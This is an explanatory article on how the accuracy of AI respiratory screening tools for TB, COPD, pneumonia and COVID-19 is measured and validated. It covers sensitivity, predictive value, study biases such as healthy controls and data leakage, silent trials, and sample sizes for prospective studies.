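# Prospective clinical validation of AI respiratory screening tools before front-line use

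## What AI respiratory screening tools do and how their accuracy is measured

AI respiratory screening tools use a chest X-ray, a recording of coughs or breath sounds, a breathing test, or a description of symptoms to estimate how likely a person is to have a lung disease. They mainly target tuberculosis (TB), pneumonia, lung cancer and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways often caused by smoking. Prospective clinical validation means testing a tool on new patients, in the kind of clinic that would use it, under rules that the researchers set before the first patient enrols.

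Many of these tools are meant for front-line use, that is, use by the staff who first see a patient in primary care, emergency departments or community screening, often with no radiologist or lung specialist on site. Screening looks for disease in people whether or not they have symptoms. Triage decides which patients with symptoms go on to a further test or are first to see a doctor.

The case for the tools rests on missed TB cases and a shortage of people to read X-rays. *Clinical outcomes of participants of a TB prevalence survey* estimates that 10.8 million people fell ill with TB in 2023 and 1.25 million died. Barrett, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI-powered digital stethoscopes*, estimate that current screening programmes missed 2.7 million people with the disease. England has too few people to read its more than eight million chest X-rays a year, and only about 1.4% of those requested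 by general practitioners (GPs) show lung cancer, according to Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*.

### Four families of tool

Chest X-ray software has the strongest official backing. In TB work, it is called computer-aided detection (CAD). It reads a digital chest X-ray and gives a score for how likely disease is. The World Health Organization (WHO) accepts CAD in place of a human reader for TB screening or triage of people aged 15 and over, in populations where it recommends TB screening. WHO (2025) kept that advice as a conditional recommendation. A trained operator still has to take the X-ray, but the person who acts on the score need not know how to read one. A person with a high score goes on to a molecular test or a culture, which a definite diagnosis still requires, as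 *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia* explains. Hospitals can also use similar software to move suspicious X-rays up the queue for reporting, which was the intended job of the program that Bramley and colleagues studied in Greater Manchester. That program looks for 124 separate findings.

Cough programs run on an ordinary phone. Some count a patient's coughs to predict TB or follow its treatment, and others classify the sound of a cough. The Stop TB Partnership's *AI-Powered Cough Analysis and Monitoring* covers both uses. *Clinical validation of the Swaasa® artificial intelligence platform using cough sounds* (Thangakunam, Chandy and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Indian platform classifies coughs. The user records ten seconds of coughing with the phone 10 to 20 centimetres from the mouth, and the program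 removes silence, speech and background noise. One neural network processes a spectrogram, a picture of how the sound's frequencies change over time. A second processes numerical features of the cough together with the person's age, sex and symptoms, and a final layer combines the two. The program then gives a result of normal or abnormal, an estimate of what a breathing test would find, and a label for one of four diseases, including asthma and COPD.

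AI stethoscopes record sounds from the chest wall and either detect abnormal ones, such as crackles and wheezes, or give a TB result directly. Barrett and colleagues put the hardware cost at about $50 to $500, compared with $21,505 to $56,560 for portable X-ray equipment. They think the devices would be most useful for people poorly served by X-rays: rural communities, pregnant women, and children under 15, whom WHO's advice on CAD does not cover. A community health worker could use a device, and a positive result should lead to a confirmatory TB test, as a high CAD score does.

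Spirometry is a breathing test in which the patient inhales fully and blows out as hard as possible into a mouthpiece. The machine measures how much air leaves in the first second and how much leaves in total, and a low ratio of the first amount to the total suggests narrowed airways. According to *Information about the technologies* by NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England, the software can check whether the blow was good enough to use, name the pattern, and suggest a diagnosis. Health professionals use it in primary care and community diagnostic centres. In *Digital technologies for applying algorithms to spirometry* (2026), NICE cleared one program, ArtiQ.Spiro, for NHS use on condition that a clinical assessment comes first and a health professional makes the final diagnosis. This condition matters because a suggestion of COPD directly informs treatment decisions,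 and there is no equivalent of the sputum test to catch a mistake.

The fourth family includes symptom-checklist models and speech models. *AI Methods Tailored to Influenza, RSV, HIV, and SARS-CoV-2* lists a model that uses only a symptom checklist to identify infants likely to have respiratory syncytial virus. The checklist suits remote triage, where a positive result would prompt a swab or a visit. Speech models are further from clinical use. *Use of machine learning and voice for multiclass classification* tests whether a model can distinguish COPD from Parkinson's disease and from good health, using phone recordings of people holding the vowel "a".

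Patients also use general chatbots directly, and after reading the answer they must choose between going to hospital and staying at home. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, put 150 respiratory questions to three chatbots in July 2026, and respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Under-triage, meaning advice less urgent than the case needed, occurred in 4.7% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers and 13.3% of Grok 4.1's. On the 50 questions that described emergencies, the rates were 8% and 22%.

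### Reference standard, sensitivity, specificity

Every accuracy figure comes from comparing a tool's results with a reference standard, the test or expert judgement that researchers treat as correct. The choice of reference standard can change the figure substantially. In a study listed by the Stop TB Partnership, Timbre, a cough-analysis program for TB, had a sensitivity of 80–83% against laboratory tests and 59% against X-ray findings.

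Many lung diseases cannot be confirmed by a single test. Thangakunam and colleagues judged breathing patterns against spirometry, but had to rely on the treating doctor's diagnosis for asthma or COPD. Bektaş Aksoy, Günaydın and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic*, gave three chatbots the symptoms, examination findings and X-rays of 120 outpatients. They took the correct answer to be the one that at least two of three specialists agreed on from the same file. ChatGPT-5.2 matched that answer in 65% of cases but named none of the three lung cancers. Under this kind of standard, a program that was right where the specialists were wrong would be marked wrong.

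Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool clears. In the Swaasa study, the program flagged 2,011 of 2,179 recordings from people with a lung condition, a sensitivity of 92.3%, and cleared 667 of 827 recordings from healthy people, a specificity of 80.7%. These are counts of recordings, about two per person, so one person's cough can count more than once. The healthy people were symptom-free relatives who had come with patients, and they are probably easier to clear than people with a bad cough but healthy lungs.

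### Threshold and AUC

Most of these tools produce a score, and users must choose a threshold above which the result counts as positive. Lowering the threshold detects more people who are ill but also flags more who are healthy. A clinic in Maputo, Mozambique, used a computer-aided detection (CAD) program whose scores run from 0 to 1. The national TB programme used the manufacturer's default threshold of 0.5 pending local calibration, according to *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening*. WHO recommends a calibration study for each population, as discussed in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*.

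Bramley and colleagues measured this trade-off. There was no single score threshold to adjust, so they varied which of the software's 124 findings would flag an X-ray. With 18 findings, the software caught 90.8% of known lung cancers and flagged 10.8% of the X-rays that GPs had requested. With 41 findings, it caught 97.3% and flagged 37.9%. A group of radiologists, radiographers and chest physicians chose 32 findings, which caught 95.9% and flagged 21.6%. The widest setting caught 83 more of the 1,282 cancers than the narrowest, but made the priority queue three and a half times as long.

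Researchers often prefer a measure that needs no threshold, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen person with the disease higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. *Validation of artificial intelligence spirometry diagnostic support software in primary care* (Sunjaya, Edwards and Harvey, 2025) tested a spirometry program on stored breathing tests from London clinics. *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Spirometry in Primary Healthcare* (Alobaidi, 2026) gives the program's AUC as 0.914 for COPD and 0.814 for asthma. For cough programs that look for TB, the Stop TB Partnership found AUCs from 0.61 to 0.95, mostly on data from the same source as the training data.

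AUC is useful for comparing tools but much less useful to a nurse, who works at one threshold. Two tools with the same AUC can differ considerably in how many cases they detect at the false-alarm rate a clinic can manage.

### The same tool in two populations

What the nurse wants to know is the positive predictive value: the share of flagged people who have the disease. It depends on the tool and also on the prevalence, the share of the people tested who are ill:

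positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a tool with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the minimum that WHO asks of a TB triage test, is used on 10,000 people in each of two groups. In community screening, 0.5% of them are ill, the lowest prevalence at which screening whole populations is proposed. Among clinic patients with a long cough, 22% are ill.

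| Out of 10,000 people | Community screening (0.5% ill) | Clinic patients with a long cough (22% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 50 | 2,200 |
| Ill people whom the tool flags | 45 | 1,980 |
| Ill people whom the tool misses | 5 | 220 |
| People without the disease whom the tool flags | 2,985 | 2,340 |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 1.5% | 46% |
| Share of cleared people who are ill | 0.07% | 3.9% |

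In the community, staff have to do a confirmatory test on 67 people for each case they find, compared with just over two in the clinic. But a negative result is less reliable in the clinic, where about one in 26 patients the tool clears has the disease, so clinicians there can't rule it out on a negative result alone.

At low prevalence, improving specificity raises the share of flagged people who are ill far more than improving sensitivity does. In the community example, catching every case would raise that share only from 1.5% to 1.6%. Raising specificity from 70% to 90%, with sensitivity unchanged, would raise it to 4.3%.

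The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the tool moves from clinic to community, but they may not. Most studies of CAD tested people with symptoms, or took sputum from people without symptoms only if their X-rays looked suspicious. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* notes that there are few data on people who feel well but have mildly abnormal X-rays, whom community screening is meant to find.

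Prevalence also distorts published figures. In the Swaasa data, 92.6% of flagged recordings came from people with a lung condition, but so did nearly three quarters of all the recordings. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a population where one person in ten is ill, the figure would be about 35%. Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1% of the GP X-rays showed a detectable cancer, which would make 4.4% of flagged X-rays cancers. When they varied the assumed prevalence from 0.5% to 2%, their specificity rose only from 78.7% to 79.9%. Over the same range, the predictive value rises from about 2.2% to 8.9%.

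### From input to patient benefit

For a screening tool to help a patient, staff must get a usable input, the output must be correct, a clinician must act on it, the next step (a laboratory test, a scan, a specialist) must be available, and the resulting care must improve the patient's outcome. *AI as an intervention* argues for working through these steps backwards, starting from the patient outcome and asking what the software would have to do to change it.

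The first step, getting a usable recording or test, fails more often than accuracy tables suggest. In *Wheeze detection in real-world pediatric care*, 74% of the smartphone recordings that doctors and parents made of children's lungs in hospital met the quality standard. If a tool with 90% sensitivity analysed only those recordings and nobody repeated the failed ones, it would flag about 67 of every 100 ill children. Spirometry has the same problem: Alobaidi cites an American study of primary care offices in which only 60% of patients produced a test good enough for clinical use.

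At the Maputo clinic, patients had an X-ray on the day of admission and the software scored it, but the score was not part of the live workflow. Clinicians decided on tests and treatment from laboratory results, their own examination and their own reading of the image, so the program could not have changed anyone's care, however accurate it was.

In the community example, the tool flags 3,030 people. If the programme can afford 1,000 molecular tests and gives them to flagged people at random, it will find about 15 of the 50 cases. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* argues that a moderately accurate model is worth having if it safely directs scarce confirmatory tests, and that a very accurate one may have no usable place in the workflow.

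### Which study tests which link

A retrospective accuracy study runs the tool on existing data, gathered for another purpose or before anyone had set the study question. Sunjaya and colleagues did this with breathing tests from 2015 to 2019. This design is quick and cheap, but it tests whether the output is correct only on inputs that were good enough to keep.

A prospective accuracy study sets its rules before enrolling new patients, then tests each of them with both the tool and the reference standard. Thangakunam and colleagues recruited eligible patients consecutively and locked the algorithm before validation, so neither the model nor its thresholds could change. Patients, therapists and physicians did not see the tool's report. Such a study tests whether the output is correct in patients the tool could not have been tuned to. It can also test whether inputs are usable, but only if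 the researchers count the unusable ones. The Swaasa team dropped noisy and invalid recordings before the analysis, so its accuracy figures exclude them.

Silent evaluation, or "shadow mode", runs the tool on live patients in the intended setting while hiding its output from the staff treating them. It overlaps with the prospective accuracy study, but the tool works on the clinic's own stream of data and there may be no reference standard. It is best at measuring practical matters such as missing data, delays and the number of alerts per day. It can also expose a failure that stored data hid. In *The silent trial* (2022), researchers ran a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live patients, which is no better than chance. The patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After the team corrected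 for this, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91.

Many silent evaluations don't include that kind of check. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 of them from 2015 to 2025; most reported AUC and similar measures, and far fewer compared the outputs with a clinical ground truth on site. In the Manchester study, the software ran silently on 13,802 consecutive GP X-rays over two months, and nobody followed those patients up. The study measured sensitivity on a separate set of 1,282 past patients with lung cancer, all of whose original X-ray reports had described an abnormality. That set leaves out cancers that the human reader missed, where a second reader would help most, and cancers that don't show on an X-ray, which make up as much as a fifth of the total. If the software misses all the cancers that don't show, its sensitivity for lung cancer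 as a whole could be nearer 77% than 96%. The firm result is that the software would have put 21.6% of GP X-rays in the priority queue, which a department can use to plan its workload.

Feasibility studies test whether staff can get a usable input on an ordinary working day and whether they keep using the tool. Barrett and colleagues describe one in Sylhet, Bangladesh, where community health workers used an AI stethoscope on children for a year and a half. The workers preferred it to their old stethoscopes but struggled with background noise and with keeping it charged.

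Clinician experiments test whether an AI tool's advice changes clinicians' decisions by giving the same cases to clinicians with and without it. *Comparing performance of primary care clinicians in the interpretation of SPIROmetry* (Doe, El-Emir and colleagues, 2024) sets out the plan for one such experiment, the SPIRO-AID trial, in which primary care clinicians interpreted 50 real spirometry records. According to Alobaidi, clinicians who had the software's help scored 9.0 percentage points higher on the preferred diagnosis. The trial randomised clinicians and used old records, so their answers did not affect any patient's treatment.

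Only a randomised trial in routine care, which assigns patients or clinics by chance to care with or without the tool, can test the whole chain at once. A trial that measures only the time to diagnosis or the number of cases found doesn't show whether patients did better. A trial that finds no difference doesn't by itself show which link failed, and trials are expensive, so it is worth testing the earlier links first.

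## Why accuracy on stored data is often too high

Most AI respiratory tools are first tested on existing recordings or images, and their accuracy often looks good enough for a clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for tuberculosis detection from cough sounds* (Sahoo, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of programs that detect TB from a cough. Seven had enough data to pool, and their combined sensitivity was 91% and specificity 89%, better than the 90% and 70% that WHO asks of a triage test.

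The CODA TB DREAM Challenge, an open competition, produced much lower figures. Teams had four months to build programs from one shared set of cough recordings. The organisers then scored the programs on people whose recordings the teams had never received. Eleven programs that used only the sound reached AUCs of 0.69 to 0.74, as Jaganath, Sieberts and colleagues report in *Accelerating Cough-Based Algorithms for Pulmonary Tuberculosis Screening* (2025). When set to catch 80% of TB cases, the best program cleared only 55.5% of the people without TB.

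Much of the gap probably comes from who took part. All 2,143 adults in the challenge had coughed for at least two weeks and had come to an outpatient clinic, like the people a triage tool would be used on. Sahoo and colleagues rated ten of the 14 studies they reviewed as having a high risk of bias in patient selection, and could not judge the risk in the other four. Thirteen of the 14 tested their programs only offline, outside any clinical workflow. Three of the seven pooled studies had fewer than 80 participants, and smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy, which suggests that small studies with poor results often go unpublished.

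### Healthy people in the comparison group

A triage tool has to distinguish people with TB from people who are coughing for other reasons. Many studies instead compare confirmed patients with healthy volunteers, who are easier to tell apart. A review, *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, notes that a substantial proportion of cough studies select cases and controls separately in this way, and that both groups may differ from the people who come for screening.

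A Zambian study included both kinds of comparison group, so it shows how much the choice matters. Ma, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning for Tuberculosis Screening in a High-burden Setting using Cough Analysis*, enrolled 512 adults at two hospitals in Lusaka and obtained usable recordings from 500. Of these, 201 had TB confirmed by a molecular test, 150 had symptoms from another lung disease, and 149 were healthy, including caregivers and health workers. The researchers took neural networks pretrained on large amounts of speech, trained them further on three-second clips of coughing, and combined the output with each person's age, gender, body mass index and symptoms.

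| AUC for telling TB patients from | Cough alone | Cough and symptoms | Cough and all details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else (299 people) | 0.852 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Patients with other lung disease (150) | 0.801 | 0.803 | 0.842 |
| Healthy people (149) | 0.904 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Every TB patient had symptoms and no healthy participant did, so information about symptoms separated those two groups almost perfectly. It barely helped distinguish TB from other lung diseases. The AUC against a mixed group is the average of the AUCs against its parts, weighted by their size, so the overall AUC of 0.921 is the average of 0.842 against patients with other lung diseases and 1.000 against healthy participants. If the team had recruited nine healthy people for every patient with another lung disease, the same model would have scored about 0.98.

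The effect also appears at a fixed threshold, although the paper's sensitivity and specificity columns seem to be swapped. At a threshold of 0.38, Ma and colleagues report a sensitivity of 90.3% against everyone else and 80.6% against patients with other lung disease, with a specificity of 73.1% in both comparisons. But sensitivity can't differ between the comparisons, because both include the same 201 TB patients. The group sizes and predictive values fit only if the model cleared 90.3% of all people without TB (270 of 299) and 80.6% of patients with other lung disease (121 of 150), and caught 73.1% of TB cases (147 of 201).

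On that reading, the model correctly ruled out TB in all 149 healthy people, and all 29 false positives were patients with another lung disease. It missed 54 of the 201 TB cases. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model meets WHO's 90% sensitivity target, but with the columns corrected, the highest sensitivity at any threshold they list is 83.1%. A threshold that reaches 90% may exist, since the AUC is fairly high, but the paper doesn't give one.

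### Clues in the recording

A confounder is a feature linked to both the disease and the recording, which a model can learn instead of the disease. In Lusaka, staff recorded TB patients after the other participants to limit infection, and 48% of the TB patients were recorded on days when the team recorded only TB patients. Ma and colleagues trained and tested a model on stretches of audio without coughs. It still reached an AUC of 0.699, so the model could partly identify TB patients from background noise.

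They then ran a cough-trained model on the background noise alone, and its AUC fell to 0.586. They concluded that any confounding was minimal. The check is sensible, but noise that the model can barely classify on its own could still shift the model's score when it lies under a cough.

Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize*, found a larger problem in the challenge data, where TB rates and the phones used for recording differed by country. They built a close copy of the challenge's best model and averaged its predicted probability of TB among people without TB in each country. These averages rose almost linearly with the country's TB rate (R² = 0.95, though from only a few countries), so the predictions partly reflected where a recording came from. A single threshold for all countries would flag nearly everyone in a country with a lot of TB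 and nearly no one in a country with little. A second version used a narrower range of frequencies and training data balanced by country as well as by diagnosis. This weakened the relationship, cutting its slope from 1.20 to 0.33, but did not eliminate it.

### The same people in training and test data

In a Kenyan dataset that Zhang and colleagues used, most participants contributed between 100 and 200 coughs, and a few contributed more than 1,000. Suppose a researcher has 100 coughs from each of 100 people and sets aside a random fifth of the coughs for testing. Nearly everyone then has about 80 coughs in the training data and 20 in the test data. A model that learned to recognise each person's throat, phone and room could give the right answer almost every time without having learned anything about TB.

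The remedy is to split the data by person, so that nobody appears in both the training and test sets. Kafentzis and Selisios (2026) split the data this way for the public baseline model in *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio*, which they built partly because earlier studies differed too much in data and methods for their results to be compared. Splitting by person only works if every recording is assigned to the right person. Zhang and colleagues found a few recordings in a Zambian dataset with the wrong participant's number, which would have put one person in both sets. They caught the errors because several devices had recorded each session at once, and recordings that should have matched did not.

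### Choosing the threshold after seeing the answers

Researchers can try many thresholds on a set of patients and report the one that does best on those same patients. Some of that threshold's advantage will be luck and won't carry over to new patients. Ma and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.35 to 0.55 and chose 0.38 based on results from the same participants they used to report accuracy.

Choosing among models also inflates accuracy on stored data. Zhang and colleagues compared many combinations of sound features and model types and kept the one with the best average on the held-out parts of each dataset. They warn that their within-dataset AUCs are therefore upper bounds.

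The cough challenge avoided this problem by splitting its data three ways. Teams trained their programs on data from 1,105 people and could check their progress up to five times on data from another 248. The organisers withheld data from the remaining 790 people until the programs were final, so no team could adjust a program to fit it.

### Leaving out the unclear cases

Ma and colleagues excluded people who had previously had TB and people whose molecular test gave a "trace" result, meaning it found barely detectable amounts of TB DNA. In the cough challenge, the programs' scores rose with the amount of TB DNA in the sputum, so people with trace results are probably among the hardest for a cough program to detect. A study that excludes them will tend to overstate sensitivity.

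Such exclusions can remove most of the stored records. In *Triaging Patients With Artificial Intelligence for Respiratory Symptoms in Primary Care*, Ellertsson, Hlynsson and colleagues (2023) describe an Icelandic model meant to sort patients by risk before they saw a GP, using only facts that a patient could report or measure. They took these facts from notes that doctors had written after seeing patients. Out of 44,007 notes, they dropped 26,830 that were shorter than 250 characters. They drew 7,000 from the rest and dropped another 3,740 that mentioned fewer than eight clinical features. In use, the model would also have to triage patients about whom a doctor would write very little.

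Only five of the 1,164 patients in the two test sets had an X-ray with signs of pneumonia. None of them was in the five lowest risk groups, and the researchers suggest that clinics could stop sending patients in those groups for X-rays. But about 60% of all patients were in the higher risk groups, so a random score would have put all five there roughly one time in eleven.

### The UK study of COVID-19 audio

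Research on detecting COVID-19 from audio is a clear example of this problem affecting a whole field. By July 2022, researchers had published 93 papers suggesting that software could detect the infection from coughs, speech or breathing, and 44 of them reported performance above 0.90. A working test would have let anyone with a phone check themselves at almost no cost. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examined the idea as part of the UK government's pandemic response.

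Between March 2021 and March 2022, the researchers invited volunteers through REACT, a survey that tested a random sample of people in England for the virus, and through NHS Test and Trace, the national testing service, where the great majority of people were tested because they had symptoms. On a web page, volunteers answered health questions and recorded four clips: a sentence about afternoon tea, three sharp breaths out, one forced cough, and three forced coughs in a row. The researchers linked the clips to each person's result on a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material. After they removed 5,157 records with missing or unreliable data, 67,842 people remained, of whom 23,514 were infected. They fixed their analysis plan in advance.

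With participants divided at random into training and test groups, the best model, which used a spoken sentence, reached an AUC of 0.846, in line with earlier studies. The same type of model did somewhat worse on three coughs (0.809) and on one cough (0.790).

The way people joined the study explains most of that result. Among the infected participants, 96% had symptoms, compared with 27% of the uninfected. In this group, a rule that classified everyone with symptoms as infected would have had an AUC of 0.85, as good as the neural network. In the general population, where the researchers assumed that 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms, the same rule would have scored 0.73. A model could therefore score well in the study just by detecting that someone sounded ill.

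To remove this effect, Coppock and colleagues built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people. Each combination of age band, gender, recruitment channel and answers to six questions about symptoms and asthma occurred equally often in both groups. The AUC fell to 0.619, and it was 0.621 on a second matched set of people who joined after November 2021. Training the model on matched data as well made little difference (0.635 and 0.604). Further analyses suggested that some of the remaining signal came from unmeasured differences, such as the recording environment or unreported symptoms, rather than from the disease, though the researchers call this evidence inconclusive.

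Testing on new data did not by itself expose the problem. The model had an AUC of 0.800 on regions, ethnic groups and first languages kept out of training, and 0.818 on an unmatched set of everyone who joined after November 2021. These people had joined through the same two channels as the earlier participants, so infection and symptoms were correlated in the new data as they were in the old.

Coppock and colleagues defend matching on symptoms on the grounds that people already know whether they have a cough and can report it in a questionnaire. Matching could still seem too strict, since COVID-19 does cause coughs and sore throats, and a model that detects them is picking up real symptoms of the disease. But a recording is worth collecting only if it adds something to the questionnaire answers.

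They tested this by drawing a sample of participants that resembled the general population. A model using only questionnaire answers (symptoms, existing lung conditions, age, gender, smoking and ethnicity) had an AUC of 0.757. The audio model had an AUC of 0.733, and a model using both answers and audio had 0.787. On a dataset collected by another group, the questionnaire model's lead over the audio model was larger, at 0.79 to 0.68.

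Whether the extra 0.03 from combining the two is worth having depends on what errors cost. The researchers measured a test's value in infections prevented. If a wrong all-clear does no additional harm, the formula comes to:

net infections prevented per person tested = prevalence × sensitivity × (R − c) − (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) × c

R is the number of people whom an infected person would otherwise infect, and c is the harm of isolating one person, measured in infections. Suppose R is 1 and the any-symptom rule, with 65% sensitivity and 80% specificity, is used to test 1,000 people, 2% of whom have the virus. The rule finds 13 infected people and also flags 196 uninfected people. If c is 0.02, testing prevents a net total of about nine infections. If c is 0.2, the harm of isolating the uninfected people outweighs the benefit of finding the infected ones, and the net loss is equivalent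 to about 29 infections. Whether the combined model was better than the questionnaire depended on prevalence, R and c.

### Audio work since then

Much of the research on cough audio has since focused on TB, using shared datasets and laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. The cough challenge, which was part of this work, repeated the UK finding about questionnaires. When teams added routine clinical details to the cough recordings, AUCs rose to between 0.78 and 0.83, and the best program correctly ruled out TB in 73.8% of people without it while detecting 80% of cases. The organisers' model using clinical details alone reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.832 for the best program that used both, so the sound added very little.

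The challenge's hidden test set came from the same seven countries and the same studies as its training data. *External validation of cough-based algorithms for pulmonary tuberculosis screening* (2026) tested the eleven cough-only programs on 303 coughing adults at health facilities in Lima, Peru, and the AUCs dropped from 0.689–0.743 to 0.480–0.615. Zhang and colleagues point out that the Peruvian team had followed a closely matched recording protocol.

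Zhang and colleagues then tried to find out why such models do worse on data from other sources. They trained models on each of three collections of coughs, from Zambia, from Kenya and from the challenge, and tested them on the others. The best model, trained on the Zambian data, had an AUC of 0.76 on coughs from that collection. It did almost as well on forced coughs from Kenya (0.74), but its AUC fell to 0.63 on spontaneous coughs from the same Kenyan study and to 0.58 on the challenge data. Models trained on the other two collections scored below 0.6 on data from outside their own collection.

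The recording device is one cause. Participants in the Zambian collection had often coughed in front of several devices at once, so the researchers could compare devices on the same coughs. AUCs generally fell when they tested a model on a device not used in its training. On the audio recorder, models trained on a single phone had AUCs between 0.655 and 0.725, and a model trained on all three phones had an AUC of 0.732.

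They also trained a simple model on nine clinical facts, including age, HIV status, fever and weight loss. Trained in Zambia, it scored 0.75 there and 0.65 to 0.66 on the other collections. Zhang and colleagues take this steadier result as a sign that recording conditions harm the cough models' accuracy more than differences between populations do. But the clinical model also lost about 0.1, so the populations must matter too. Most of the cough models still did better than chance on new data, so coughs probably do carry some information about TB, but nobody has yet shown that it adds much to the answers to a few questions.

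### What good retrospective work can show

These checks are still necessary with large datasets, but they are easier to run. *Conversational Speech for Respiratory Triage in Primary Care* describes models trained on recordings of 514,377 visits by 379,225 adults to a network of American clinics. The researchers set 11 tasks, most of them harder than telling sick people from healthy ones, such as distinguishing lower-airway from upper-airway infections. They kept each patient's visits together when splitting the data. AUCs ranged from 0.602 to 0.745.

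For each task, the researchers also compared the speech model with six simple predictors, each using one fact about the patient's background, location or time of visit. The speech model beat all of them in only six of the 11 tasks. It was worse at telling pneumonia from other infections of the lower airways than a predictor that used only the patient's city, probably because clinics in different places record the diagnosis differently. Without that comparison, the pneumonia result might have looked like a modest success.

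The spirometry study by Sunjaya and colleagues shows how informative a carefully designed study of stored data can be. It used breathing tests from 1,113 consecutive primary care patients, so nobody picked out typical cases or added healthy volunteers. Specialists decided each diagnosis from the patient's medical notes and other tests, and the analysis was blinded. The software identified 456 of 543 cases of COPD, a sensitivity of 84.0%, with a specificity of 86.8%. It also identified 187 of 249 cases of interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs, but only 59 of 107 cases of asthma.

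In these results, the software looks promising for COPD, but a clinic would be unwise to rely on it for asthma. Almost half of these patients had COPD, and the software's positive predictive value for the disease was about 86%. That would fall to about 61% in a clinic where one patient in five has COPD. The data also can't show how accurate the software would be on tests performed by current staff with current equipment.

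*X-rays in the AI age* (2025), a meta-analysis of AI programs that look for TB on chest X-rays, found higher accuracy, sensitivity and specificity in retrospective studies than in prospective ones. But it also found higher accuracy when researchers tested programs on outside data (96.5%) than on data from the original source (88.6%), the opposite of what one would expect if programs mainly failed on unfamiliar data. Differences between the studies' patients could produce either pattern, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a given program will lose in clinical use.

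Retrospective studies are still the cheapest way to find out that a tool is not ready. The Lima study needed only 303 people to show that eleven cough programs did not work well enough there. A clinic that had bought one of them would have learned the same thing through mistakes in screening its own patients. If a tool does well on unselected patients from a place that supplied none of its training data, and adds something to what staff can learn by asking patients questions, that justifies testing it on new patients with its threshold fixed beforehand, but not yet using it on the front line.

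## Prospective accuracy studies of cough and lung-sound tools

A prospective accuracy study is reliable only if its rules are sound. Researchers can enrol new patients and still choose the easy cases, exclude difficult recordings or set the threshold late. ResApp, an Australian phone app that diagnosed lung disease from coughs, shows how much this matters. It did well on new patients in Perth and badly on new patients in the United States.

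### Rules for a sound study

Researchers should enrol consecutive patients, meaning every eligible person who arrives, in the setting where staff would use the tool. A research nurse who chooses whom to approach may favour cooperative patients with an obvious cough. Researchers can also learn little about community screening from a study of people who come to a clinic coughing. About half of the people with confirmed TB found by community screening report no symptoms on a questionnaire, according to *Evaluating smartphone-based cough frequency monitoring for tuberculosis screening and triage in Uganda*.

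The algorithm and its threshold have to stay fixed from the first patient to the last. If the developer updates the program during the study, the final accuracy figure averages results from different versions, but a clinic will get only one of them.

Everyone in the study needs the reference standard, including the people the tool clears. Suppose 100 participants have TB, the tool flags 70 of them, and the researchers give only flagged people a laboratory test. They will find only those 70 cases and report a sensitivity of 100%, when the true figure is 70%. If testing everyone costs too much, they can test all the flagged people and a random tenth of the rest, and count each missed case in that tenth as ten.

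The doctors who decide the diagnosis must not see the tool's output, and the people who run the tool must not know the diagnosis. This blinding matters most for diseases without a definitive test, because a doctor who knows the tool has flagged pneumonia may be more likely to hear signs of it in the patient's chest.

The results should include failed recordings, since a clinic still has to do something with those patients. The researchers should write down a pass mark before they see any data, then apply it to the lower end of the confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Readers can check this only if the paper reports it. *TRIAGE* (2026) criticizes diagnostic AI papers for often omitting how the researchers chose the threshold and handled missing data, and points to STARD-AI, a reporting checklist that covers such details.

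### How many patients

The size of the study depends on how precise the answer must be. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* sets out the usual formula, known as Buderer's. At the standard 95% confidence level it is:

people with the disease needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin²

To estimate an expected sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points either way at 95% confidence, a study needs 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0025, or 139 people with the disease. Researchers don't know in advance who has the disease, so they have to divide this number by the prevalence to find how many people to enrol.

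| Margin around 90% sensitivity | People with the disease | Total at 22% prevalence | Total at 0.5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 35 | about 160 | 7,000 |
| ±5 points | 139 | about 630 | about 28,000 |
| ±3 points | 385 | 1,750 | 77,000 |

The formula is an approximation that slightly underestimates the number of cases needed when sensitivity is high. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, which advises on evaluating tests for an enzyme deficiency, lists 158 cases for the same target. That figure fits the more conservative exact method and would raise the total sample sizes to about 720 and 31,600. Neither setting needs extra participants to estimate specificity. At 22% prevalence, a study of 630 people includes about 490 without the disease, enough to estimate a specificity of 70% to within about 4 points.

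A proper study of community screening requires sputum tests on about 28,000 people, most of whom feel well. This is probably the main reason developers test their tools on clinic patients and hope the figures also apply in the community.

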